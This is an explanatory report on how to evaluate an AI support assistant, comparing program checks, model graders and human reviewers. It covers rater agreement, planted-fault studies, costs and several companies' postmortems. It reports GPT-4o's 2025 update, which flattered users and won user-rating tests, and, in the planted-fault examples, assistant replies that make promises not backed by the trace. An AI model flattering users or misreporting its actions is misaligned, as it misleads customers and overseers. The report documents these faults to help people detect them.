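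Raters should label independently before any discussion and without seeing an automated grader's decisions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label quotes from community conversations by theme, and showed some of them labels suggested by a model. Workers adopted so many of the suggestions that the mix of labels changed significantly, and the model scored higher when judged against those labels. The suggestions also didn't save time. Workers who saw GPT-4's labels on the main set of quotes took 66 to 79 seconds per item, compared with 54 for those who saw none, though an extra question about the suggestions may explain the difference.

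Raters also shouldn't know which version of a feature wrote an output, though this is hard to hide completely. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI had professionals compare work by models and human experts on tasks from 44 occupations. The researchers removed model names from the files but left the content unchanged, and they acknowledge that style may have revealed some models. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

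*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports a study in which three senior physicians judged a model's answers to 159 test items against a list of criteria. None of them had helped write the criteria, and none saw the others' verdicts or the automated grader's. The researchers then compared each physician's verdicts with those of the other two. Where those two disagreed, a fourth physician decided the reference verdict. This measured how well a physician does on the task and gave the researchers a fair standard for the automated grader.

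Having a second reviewer label only some of the responses takes less work than having both label them all. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied how models respond when users disagree with them. One expert labelled 320 responses, and a second independently labelled 100 of them. On the outcome of the disputed claim, kappa was only 0.52 between the model grader and the first expert, but it was only 0.54 between the two experts, so much of the difficulty probably lay in the question. Without the second expert, the researchers might have spent weeks trying to fix the grader.

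When raters disagree, *AI Evals* suggests that they meet to discuss which part of the rubric caused the disagreement and what rule would settle similar cases. They then add the rule to the rubric and relabel the outputs it affects. If they still disagree, an expert decides and records the reason.

### How often experts agree

Anthropic describes human grading as "gold standard quality" but lists disagreement and fatigue among its problems. Experts disagree a lot. In *GDPval*, where each comparison took over an hour on average, agreement between two experts grading the same work averaged 70.8%. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and calculated agreement as 1 minus the difference between two verdicts. Two graders choosing at random would score 50% if they never called a tie, and 56% if they used all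 three answers equally often. An automated grader's agreement with the experts averaged 65.7%.

These were overall preferences, like those between the research plans. But experts also disagree on yes-or-no criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians of whether a response met a given criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, nearly all of which had two graders. They answered yes 77% of the time, and two physicians answering at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35%. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.36.

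The cause of the disagreement is mostly unclear. Physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad responses and disagreed on those in between, which is partly inevitable because the analysis used their own verdicts to define quality. When the conversation left out context or used ambiguous wording, they disagreed on 28.0% of cases, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. Real medical uncertainty had almost no effect (13.4%). The shop should therefore show its reviewers the order and the policy along with the reply, though Borgohain and Mariathas caution that missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

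Some of the rest may come from individuals being inconsistent. No physician in the data judged the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with borderline abnormalities repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. People can also contradict their group's earlier decisions. Software maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written changes that their projects had already merged. The shop can test its own reviewers by slipping a few old traces into a new batch.

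### One deciding expert or a panel?

For most small and medium-sized companies, Husain and Shankar recommend giving a single expert, a "benevolent dictator", the final say. This avoids conflicting labels and drawn-out meetings. Husain and Shankar suspect that if a team seems to need five experts to judge one chat, the product's scope is too broad. They accept that large companies, or those working across several cultures, may need more than one expert.

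A team with only one expert, though, can't tell how much of the standard is personal to that expert. The blog post *Human evals are outsourced vibe checks* suggests putting a company's team leads in a room with a sample of existing human judgments, and predicts that they will disagree with the rater and with each other. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict, which a team can't check with only one.

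In the HealthBench data, differences in the physicians' general leniency account for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. The figures still imply a standard deviation in leniency of about 6.6 percentage points, so replacing one physician with another could easily move a pass rate by that much. This matters less if the shop wants to compare two versions of its assistant, because the same head of support can grade both and a constant leniency largely cancels out. It matters more if the shop wants to publish a pass rate or compare this year's with one from a previous head of support.

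Most of the variation, 81.8%, comes from how a particular physician judged a particular case, together with chance. A panel can average out much of this. If three reviewers each judge a reply correctly 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. But real reviewers make some of the same mistakes, and a vote can't settle what the shop's standard should be. The shop could sensibly have its head of support set the standard and a colleague independently label about a third of the replies, to catch slips and unclear rules.

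### Tired raters, and raters who use AI

Agreement can also fall as the work goes on. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in their native Setswana, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. The students' agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several raters, fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of them also gave longer and longer runs of the same label, which suggests that they were labelling without much thought.

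The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute, and 0.65 when more than a day passed between the first label and the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend having raters finish each batch within a set period. That may help, but the students were also most tired during the later batches, which had the longest gaps, so it is hard to separate the effects of delay and fatigue. The students couldn't see each other's labels, but those working at the same time could still have talked, which would raise agreement without improving the labels. The results also may not apply to support chats, which are much longer than tweets.

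Speed didn't predict agreement, although many people treat it as a sign of careless work. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared 60 pairs of stories, and one rater was very fast. The researchers kept the fast rater's ratings because that person read professionally and worked at a steady pace, and because leaving the ratings out changed the results by only about 2 to 4 percentage points. A change of that size could still decide the result if the shop is choosing between two prompts that differ by 3 points. Leaving out one rater at a time is an easy way to check for this in any study.

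Hired raters may also pass the work to a chatbot. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers written by AI. That doesn't show how common the practice is, since researchers can't notice every case. The paper also cites a study in which 34% of participants recruited through the site Prolific admitted using AI for open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the paper's survey.

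The researchers who had noticed AI use mostly relied on writing style and unusually fast answers. When a rater only ticks yes or no, there is no writing style to examine. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose having a model label the same items and checking whether workers' answers still agree with each other after accounting for the model's labels. Answers from workers who really read the items should share some information that the model's labels don't contain.

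This matters a great deal if the shop uses the ratings to test a model grader. If the raters copied their answers from a similar model, the grader's ratings will appear to match people's judgments when they actually match another model's answers.

### Ratings that follow expectations

Customers' own ratings have a further problem. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (July 2026), Morabito, McDonald and colleagues had 162 people each use one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three Claude models. Each person first saw a page introducing the model. The page described the model accurately for a third of them, named a stronger model from the same family for another third, and named a weaker one for the rest. They then used the model to recreate an image, write a message for a job application and invent funny acronyms.

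Before using the model, people who had seen the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had seen the unflattering one. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but remained. The quality of people's work depended on which model they actually used, and the description had no significant effect on it.

Morabito and colleagues then looked at what predicted the change in each person's ratings. They used two scales, one for usefulness and ease of use and one for intelligence, and standardised the results so that 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

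| Predictor | Change in usefulness rating | Change in intelligence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the work produced | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in confidence at working with it | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither figure for quality is statistically significant, perhaps partly because quality is hard to measure. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated with those of human raters at only 0.30, about the same as the human raters' scores did with each other. A noisy measure makes any relationship look weaker, although this one was good enough to detect the difference between strong and weak models. The other two predictors also had an advantage because they came from the same people as the ratings, in the same session, and someone in a good mood may give high marks to everything.

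The study also asked for general impressions of a model, which expectations can easily influence. They are much less likely to influence an employee checking whether a reply says "five to seven working days". The result therefore applies most directly to star ratings and thumbs-up buttons. If the shop announces a "new, smarter assistant", the assistant's ratings could change even if its replies stay the same.

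Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity from the people who rate it, or measuring their expectations along with their ratings. The shop can easily hide from its staff which version wrote a reply. It can't hide this from customers who have read the announcement, but it can ask them a factual question, such as whether the money arrived when the assistant said it would.

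## Which faults does each kind of evaluation catch when all are run on the same outputs?

In March 2026, METR published a study that applied automated tests and expert review to the same patches, which AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. METR wanted to know whether patches that passed the benchmark's tests would also satisfy the projects' maintainers. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, and the study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they would with any contribution, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. They were not told whether a person or a model had written it.

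They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test score, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

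The baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate for human work could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. That range would put that model's adjusted score between 43% and 63%. But borderline rejections don't explain the whole gap. METR also counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard, and the agents' scores were still only about half their test scores.

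Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests. Some patches didn't solve the reported problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests could have caught the first two faults, but catching the third mostly takes a reviewer who knows the project.

METR also looked for false fails among 31 patches that the tests had rejected, covering 27 tasks. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one task (3.7%). But one in 27 is consistent with a true rate as high as 18%, and METR hadn't chosen the patches at random. So the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding that at least 16% of the benchmark's tasks are faulty.

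METR lists several limits. The study covers one benchmark and one way of running the agents. The maintainers had no automated checks to help them, and they may have recognised some of the human fixes. The agents had a single attempt, while a developer can revise a patch after feedback, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do. The agents also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do much better. Maintainers saw very few patches that had failed the tests, so the study can't measure how many broken patches they would have accepted without the tests.

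### Faults that got past a whole suite

When a company publishes an account of a bad release, it knows what the fault was and can look back at each evaluation's results. These accounts are a biased sample because companies rarely publish one about a fault that their tests caught, but they show how a suite with all three kinds of evaluation can fail.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before the release, offline tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged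 flattery during hands-on testing. None of the tests used to approve a release measured flattery either, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time.

OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because it used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training reward based on the same kind of ratings. If people tend to reward agreement, a model trained on their ratings will become more agreeable and will also do well in the test.

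Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, give hands-on testing more weight and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the A/B results look good. Under the same policy, the head of support could stop a new version of the refund assistant with a vague objection. The shop would then have to find out what prompted the objection, for example by having colleagues read more traces from the new version.

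Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults in the software and hardware that run Claude. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions, and a third sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word. The first bug began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August raised that to 16% in the worst hour.

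Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers and an initial release to a small group. The evaluations missed the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Another possible reason is that a bug affecting few answers barely changes a benchmark score. If a model usually gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, a bug that ruined 0.8% of its answers would lower the score by less than one point, while chance alone typically moves it by about 1.3 points.

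Users had been complaining since early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations, added a test for unexpected characters and decided to run quality checks continuously on the live system. Live checks can detect requests going to the wrong server, which a test set run on a separate server cannot.

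Something similar happened in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes, each of which got through for a different reason:

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how much the model reasons by default, to make it faster. Its evaluations had shown slightly worse results, and it accepted that as a reasonable trade. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
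- On 26 March, a bug made the model keep losing its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It got past reviews of the code by people and by programs, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce.
- On 16 April, a new line in the prompt told the model to keep its messages short. Weeks of testing had shown no decline. A broader set of evaluations later included one on which scores fell by 3%.

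In the first case, the evaluation detected the loss, but people misjudged its importance. In the second, the tests didn't cover the unusual situation. In the third, the right evaluation existed but wasn't in the set that Anthropic ran. Anthropic now runs a broad suite for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's prompt, and has more of its staff use exactly the version that customers get. The shop could do both, and its test cases should also include a customer who comes back to the chat after lunch.

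One of these faults was a habit of mentioning goblins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model addressed them in an oddly familiar way. When OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's replies had risen by 175% since the launch.

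When the habit grew with a later model, further counts led to the cause. A "Nerdy" personality that users could select produced 2.5% of all responses but two thirds of the goblin mentions, and a reward used to train that personality had favoured replies that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI removed the reward, filtered the training data and retired the personality. Its next model was already in training by then and needed an instruction to curb the goblin mentions. No test score had dropped at any point, and although a program that counts a word is very easy to write, someone has to think of the word to count first.

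### Faults planted in good runs

Incidents don't give detection rates, because nobody knows how many other faults went unnoticed. A researcher can measure them by copying runs that are known to be good, adding one fault to each copy and recording which graders detect it. Software engineers have long used the same method, called mutation testing, to check whether their tests catch bugs.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) applied it to a simulated support desk that handles refunds, much like the shop's. A script that always follows the procedure produced 100 correct runs. Another program made 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six types of fault, by changing one step of a correct run and replaying it. One grader was a program with eight rules. The main model grader was Qwen2.5 14B, a small model from 2024, which read either just the customer's request and the final reply or the whole trace,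 with instructions to check every step.

The model that read only the reply couldn't detect four of the six types of fault, such as a refund without an eligibility check, because they left the reply unchanged. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, but it flagged the correct originals just as often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the share of originals that a grader flags from the share of faulty copies it flags, which here gives zero. When the same model read the whole trace, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

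An even smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs. It would have ranked first among the study's graders if they had been scored only on the number of faults caught.

The hardest fault for both kinds of grader was an invented promise at the end of an otherwise correct reply. The rules missed all 50 cases because none of them checked the reply's wording. The model with the whole trace caught 9: all 8 that used one sentence about a voucher, but only 1 of the 42 that used other sentences. One reply it missed ended "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order". The trace contained no subscription, but the model judged all six steps correct and passed the run. Mohammadi didn't test a separate grader that only compares the reply's claims with the trace, which would be the obvious thing for the shop to try.

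Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 faults in the work of agents that look up patients' records and place medical orders. Three kinds of grader then examined the same faulty runs. The benchmark's own grader compared the final answer or order with what it should have been. A separate program checked the steps against rules, without the reference answers. Six open-weight models also read each trace and voted. The table shows how many faults each of them caught, for five of the eight types and overall:

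| Planted fault | Number | Benchmark's grader | Rules on the steps | Majority of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent skips a required lab check | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Order has the wrong medical code | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Dose or value has the wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Agent reports a value that contradicts the record | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| Agent never places a required order | 60 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
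| All eight types | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The benchmark's grader caught the most faults in total but accepted every run with a skipped lab check, because the final order was still right. The rules caught all of those skipped checks but missed every wrong code, because no rule covered codes. Together, the rules and the models' majority vote caught 97% of the faults, counting any fault that either one flagged. That combination needs no reference answers, so a team could also use it on live traffic, where the right answer usually isn't available.

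The models were weak at catching reported values that contradicted the record, even though they had been given the record. Ghafouri read 40 of the explanations that models gave for passing a faulty run. In nine of them, the model mentioned the contradiction but still passed the run. Showing the models the agent's reasoning made them worse at catching this type of fault, perhaps because the reasoning made the wrong value sound plausible. Using six models together was little better than using one, since they mostly made the same mistakes.

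Neither study included human reviewers or examined missing content, which seems hard for both models and people to detect. Ghafouri cites research on AI-written clinical notes in which model graders could detect added or altered content but did little better than chance on omissions. *For the record*, a review of speech technology for medical and dental notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard for reviewers to spot, because they have to notice something that isn't there. An unanswered question is easier for a reviewer at the shop to spot, because the question is in the chat.

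### Nine types of fault

The table below applies this to nine types of fault. "E" marks a judgement based on evidence from the studies and incidents above, and "R" marks one based only on reasoning. The middle column assumes that a model fills in the checklist and can read the whole trace.

| Fault | Program with a known answer or rule | Checklist filled in by a model | People reading |
|---|---|---|---|
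| Malformed output | Yes. A rule can define the valid format exactly. (R) | Partly. A model may overlook a missing bracket. (R) | Partly. Stray Thai words stand out, but a missing comma in a data file doesn't. (R) |
| Wrong fact with a known answer | Yes. A stored answer exposed all 60 misreported values. (E) | Unreliable. Six models together caught 35% of the same values. (E) | Only if the reader looks up the right value. (R) |
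| Wrong action | Yes, if a rule covers it. Rules caught all 50 unauthorised refunds. (E) | Yes. A model with the trace caught the same 50. (E) | Only if the reader opens the trace, since the reply may look normal. (R) |
| Missing content | Only if somebody listed the content and its wording is predictable. (R) | Poor. Models were near chance on omissions in clinical notes. (E) | Partly. Reviewers find omissions harder than visible mistakes. (E) |
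| Unsupported claim | Poor. Rules that ignored the wording missed all 50 invented promises. (E) | Poor with general instructions: 9 of 50. (E) | Fairly good if the reader knows what the shop really offers. (R) |
| Wrong tone | No, apart from listed words. (R) | Partly, if the criterion includes examples. (R) | Yes. Testers noticed GPT-4o's changed tone before release. (E) |
| Flattery | No. A flattering reply can have all its facts right. (R) | Only with a criterion for it. (R) | Mixed. Experts felt uneasy, while users in the test approved. (E) |
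| Rare fault | Yes, if a rule exists and the program runs on all live traffic. (R) | Partly. At a fault rate of 1%, most warnings are false. (E) | Reviewers with small samples will miss it. Many users together may report it. (E) |
| Fault nobody foresaw | No. OpenAI counted goblins only after people had noticed them. (E) | No, because the list has no criterion for it. (R) | Yes, though it can take months. (E) |

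The "rare fault" row is based on a figure from Ghafouri. If 1% of runs were faulty, only a quarter of the best model's warnings would point to a real fault, compared with 63% if 5% of runs were faulty.

The evidence is much stronger for the two automated-grader columns than for the human column. No study here had a program, a model and human reviewers all grade the same outputs, so the human column relies on incidents in which the people involved were a mix of experts, staff and customers. The middle column may understate what model graders catch when each checks one narrow criterion, because most of the models in these studies had to look for any fault.

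### Planting faults in the shop's own replies

The shop doesn't have to rely on anybody else's table, because it can plant faults in its own traces. It starts with chats that the head of support has read closely and passed. The kettle reply would qualify only after the shop had corrected the waiting time and added an answer about Saturday. Somebody then copies each trace and makes one change:

| Fault | The change |
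|---|---|
| Wrong action | The database shows a refund of $70.00, the price of the whole order |
| Missing content | The answer about Saturday disappears from the reply |
| Unsupported claim | The reply gains the sentence "I've also added a $10 voucher to your account" |
| Skipped step | The customer's agreement disappears from the chat |
| Flattery | The reply praises the customer for being so observant about the crack |

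The changed trace has to remain believable. When altering a dose, Ghafouri also changed any mention of it in the final answer, because otherwise a grader could have spotted the mismatch without knowing the right dose. Mohammadi left the original amount in the reply after changing some refunds, and notes that this gave the model an extra clue. The shop would benefit from trying both versions, because an assistant that refunds $70 and says so is a different problem from one that refunds $70 and says $48.

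Next, the shop mixes the faulty copies with the originals and has every grader judge them separately. Each human reviewer should see only one version of a chat, because a reviewer who saw both would look for the difference. Suppose the shop adds the voucher sentence to 40 replies, and its model grader fails 22 of the copies (55%) and 12 of the originals (30%). The grader therefore fails 30% of good replies, and subtracting that from 55% gives an estimate that it catches 25% of the invented promises.

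A few harmless edits make a useful control. Ghafouri included 60, such as reordering the fields of a request or adding a zero to the end of a decimal. In the shop's case, changing "$48.00" to "$48" should not change any grader's result.

Some planted faults turn out not to be faults. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) examined bugs that language models had planted in short programs and that even an extended set of tests had missed. Some exposed real gaps in the tests. For example, one program counted how often a piece of text occurs in a longer text, and no test tried an empty piece. But the paper classes seven others, about 11%, as ambiguous, because neither the task nor the tests defined the right behaviour. Similarly, if the shop does give vouchers for cracked kettles, the voucher sentence isn't a fault and can't be used to test a grader. The head of support should therefore confirm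 each planted fault before the shop counts a miss against a grader.

A grader can also get credit for the wrong reason. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026), which planted defects in software design diagrams, warns that the more possible problems a grader lists, the more likely it is to name the planted one by luck, even if most of its other complaints are invalid. So the shop should count a fault as caught only if the grader's explanation identifies it, and have a person check some of the other complaints.

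Planted faults may be easier to catch than real ones. Mohammadi also let a model run the support desk for 60 chats. The rules and a check of the outcome found faults in 13 chats, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The model grader caught only 6 of these, though it had caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops. The planted stops ended with a holding message, while the real ones often ended with something that sounded like a solution.

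Correct runs from a script can also be misleadingly uniform. Mohammadi tried an extra rule that required the tools to be used in a fixed order. It caught all 50 cases of a wrong tool and flagged none of the correct scripted runs, but it flagged 27 of the 47 real chats in which the other checks had found nothing wrong.

The shop should therefore start with real chats and copy its planted faults from real failures, such as those in the head of support's notes and in customers' complaints. It could also ask someone who has never seen the checklist, perhaps a new support employee, to invent a few, because whoever wrote the checklist will tend to plant faults that it already covers.

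## What does each kind cost, and how often should it run?

Planting faults and running every grader on the copies takes a day or two. After that, the shop has to decide which graders to run on every change, which to run every night and how many chats a person should read. Those decisions depend on what each method costs to build, run and maintain.

A program check costs almost nothing to run. Most of the expense is in writing the reference answers and correcting them whenever the policy changes. A model grader costs a little per verdict and needs a hundred or more human labels at the start. *AI Evals* also warns of weekly maintenance and coordination between developers, product managers and experts. Human review needs little preparation, but each chat takes about as long to read no matter how many have already been reviewed.

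Reading time also doesn't fall when models get cheaper. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) re-analyses GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of models with professionals. In that comparison, reviewing a draft took 27% of the time the professional would have needed for the whole task. If a person reviews every draft, the work can go at most about 3.7 times as fast, even if the model writes instantly.

### The price of one verdict

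Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about four characters in English. Suppose a grader reads 2,000 tokens (its instructions, one criterion and the relevant part of a chat) and writes 300. The table uses the prices in Anthropic's *Pricing*, as of November 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*:

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | One verdict | 30,000 verdicts |
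|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.035 cents | $10.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | 0.7 cents | $210 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 1.4 cents | $420 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 2.8 cents | $840 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 3.5 cents | $1,050 |

Both companies halve these prices for batches of requests that can wait.

The cost also depends on how much a model reasons before it answers. In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch, in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had models give 5,003 verdicts on texts such as chatbot replies and learners' essays. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, cost $1.84 in total (about 0.04 cents per verdict). Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about 11 times as much, although its prices per token were only three to four times as high. On most of the texts, it used about 680 reasoning tokens per verdict, compared with Luna's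 90. Gemini agreed with physicians more often than Luna did on HealthBench replies (80% against 70%), but not with teaching assistants on chemistry answers (76% against 78%).

Husain and Shankar's advice to build narrow graders implies a separate request for each criterion, which costs less than one might expect. Luna cost $1.84 with separate requests and $1.01 when it read the whole checklist at once. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities. It cost six cents for the whole set, and in 27 comparisons with language models it was significantly less accurate in four and more accurate in four. However, a team trying to work out why Jev is wrong has no explanations to read.

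Long outputs cost much more to grade. In *Autorubric* (2026), the paper on the software that Rao and Callison-Burch used, 5,586 verdicts on long research reports cost $130.06 with two older models, or about 2.3 cents each. The system that wrote the longest reports was the most expensive to grade.

Any budget based on these prices will soon be out of date. OpenAI cut Luna's price by roughly 80% on 30 July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), so the $1.84 run would have cost about $9 earlier that month. A newer version, GPT-6 Luna, costs about half as much per token. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens in its work and coding products, down from $0.20 and $1.20.

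The cost of human review varies mainly with how long the work takes to read. In GDPval, a professional's first review of a piece of work took 109 minutes on average, which Patwardhan and colleagues value at $86 using median wages. They say this probably understates the cost of such experienced reviewers. For students' short reflections, which are closer in length to a support chat, *Scaling Equitable Reflection Assessment in Education via Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people took about 9.6 minutes to score each one with a rubric, and a small model took 7.7 seconds.

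### A month's budget for the refund assistant

The wage below is the one that GDPval's review figures imply, and the token prices come from the table above. The other assumptions are invented:

- The assistant handles 5,000 chats a week, and a month has four weeks.
- The team has 100 test cases and runs each one three times, because replies vary. It does this for 20 changes a month, which makes 6,000 test runs.
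- Each test run costs 3 cents (10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output on Sonnet 5.5, including a model that plays the customer).
- Four program checks grade every test run. Two of them need no reference answer, so they also grade all 20,000 live chats.
- Three model graders, also on Sonnet 5.5, grade every test run and 1,000 live chats a week.
- The head of support reads 160 chats a month at five minutes each.
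- Everybody's time costs $47 an hour.

| | Four program checks | Three model graders | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, once | $1,175 (25 hours on cases and reference answers) | $1,833 (15 hours for 450 labels, 24 hours on prompts) | $376 (8 hours on a page for reading traces) |
| Running, per month | Under $1 | $210 | $627 |
| Maintaining, per month | $188 (4 hours) | $564 (12 hours) | Nothing separate |
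| Verdicts per month | 64,000 | 30,000 | 160 |
| Cost per verdict, including maintenance | 0.3 cents | 2.6 cents | $3.92 |

The test runs add $180, a cost that published figures often leave out. For instance, *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, reports about $3.50 for grading, which doesn't include generating the responses. The shop's total for the month is about $1,770, and 78% of that is for people's time.

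The verdicts in the last row differ in scope. A program or model answers one question, while the head of support judges the whole chat and may find a fault that nobody has identified yet. But reading all 20,000 live chats would take about 1,670 hours a month, the work of ten full-time employees. The three model graders could grade them all for $420.

Maintenance raises the cost of a model's verdict from 0.7 cents to 2.6 cents. Switching the graders to Haiku 5.5 would cut their running cost from $210 to $10.50, but spending one extra hour a week dealing with the cheaper model's mistakes would use up nearly all of the saving.

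By the same figures, a person is cheaper than a model grader below about 150 verdicts a month. Each of the three graders costs about $611 to build and $188 a month to maintain. With the building cost spread over a year, that is about $239 a month before the grader has graded anything. A person who answers the same yes-or-no question in two minutes costs $1.57 each time. The threshold is higher for rare faults because building the grader takes more labeling. A fault in one reply in ten needs about 600 random labels, which would take 20 hours instead of five.

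Husain and Shankar report spending 60% to 80% of their projects' development time on error analysis and evaluation, mostly on understanding failures. But clients who seek out an evaluation consultant may have more trouble with evaluation than most, so these projects may not be typical.

### How long a fault goes unnoticed

Program checks return results within seconds of a test run. The model graders must produce 900 verdicts for each change (300 runs, three questions each). At the speeds Rao and Callison-Burch measured, Luna would take under three minutes and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about 19. Running the graders as a half-price batch would save the shop about $3 per change, which is hardly worth the delay while a developer is waiting but makes sense overnight.

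Switching the assistant to a new model calls for a broader test. Descript, which makes video-editing software, replays real users' projects to measure quality, cost, speed and errors. This takes under six hours per model change (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026, *Evals for subjective, stateful agents*). Anthropic says teams without automated tests face weeks of testing when a stronger model comes out.

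Faults that appear only in live chats take longer to find. Suppose the head of support reads 15 random chats every Friday, and a new fault affects 5% of chats. Each Friday's batch has a 54% chance of including an affected chat, so on average more than nine days pass before anyone sees the fault. If it affects 1% of chats, the average is about six and a half weeks.

Running a model grader every night may not reveal the rarer fault any sooner. It would grade about 143 live chats a night, one or two of which would have the fault. A grader like the one in the first section, which failed 5 of 90 good replies, would also raise about eight false alarms, so nobody could tell from a single night's count that the fault was there. Husain and Shankar advise teams to calculate a confidence interval for each live measurement and investigate when its lower bound crosses a set limit.

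### Deciding how often to run a test

Husain and Shankar weigh three things: what the test costs to run and maintain, whether it still fails anything, and how much harm the fault would do. They offer no formula. For the shop, their reasoning might lead to this schedule:

| Test | Recent results | Harm | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund in the database is correct (program) | All pass | High | Every change |
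| The reply gives the right waiting time (cheap model) | Some fail | Medium | Every night |
| The assistant follows a new returns policy (expensive model) | All fail | Medium | As often as possible until it improves |
| The customer agreed before the refund (expensive model) | All pass | High | Before every release |
| The reply uses the customer's first name (expensive model) | All pass | Low | Retire, or replace with a program |

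Husain and Shankar disagree somewhat with Anthropic about tests that always pass. Husain and Shankar say such a test gives no new information, so the team should try to make it harder and, if that fails, run it less often or retire it. Anthropic says it can "graduate" to a regression suite, which the team runs continuously to catch faults that return. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Husain and Shankar would still run a cheap program check on every change, and an expensive grader before each release if the fault is serious enough.

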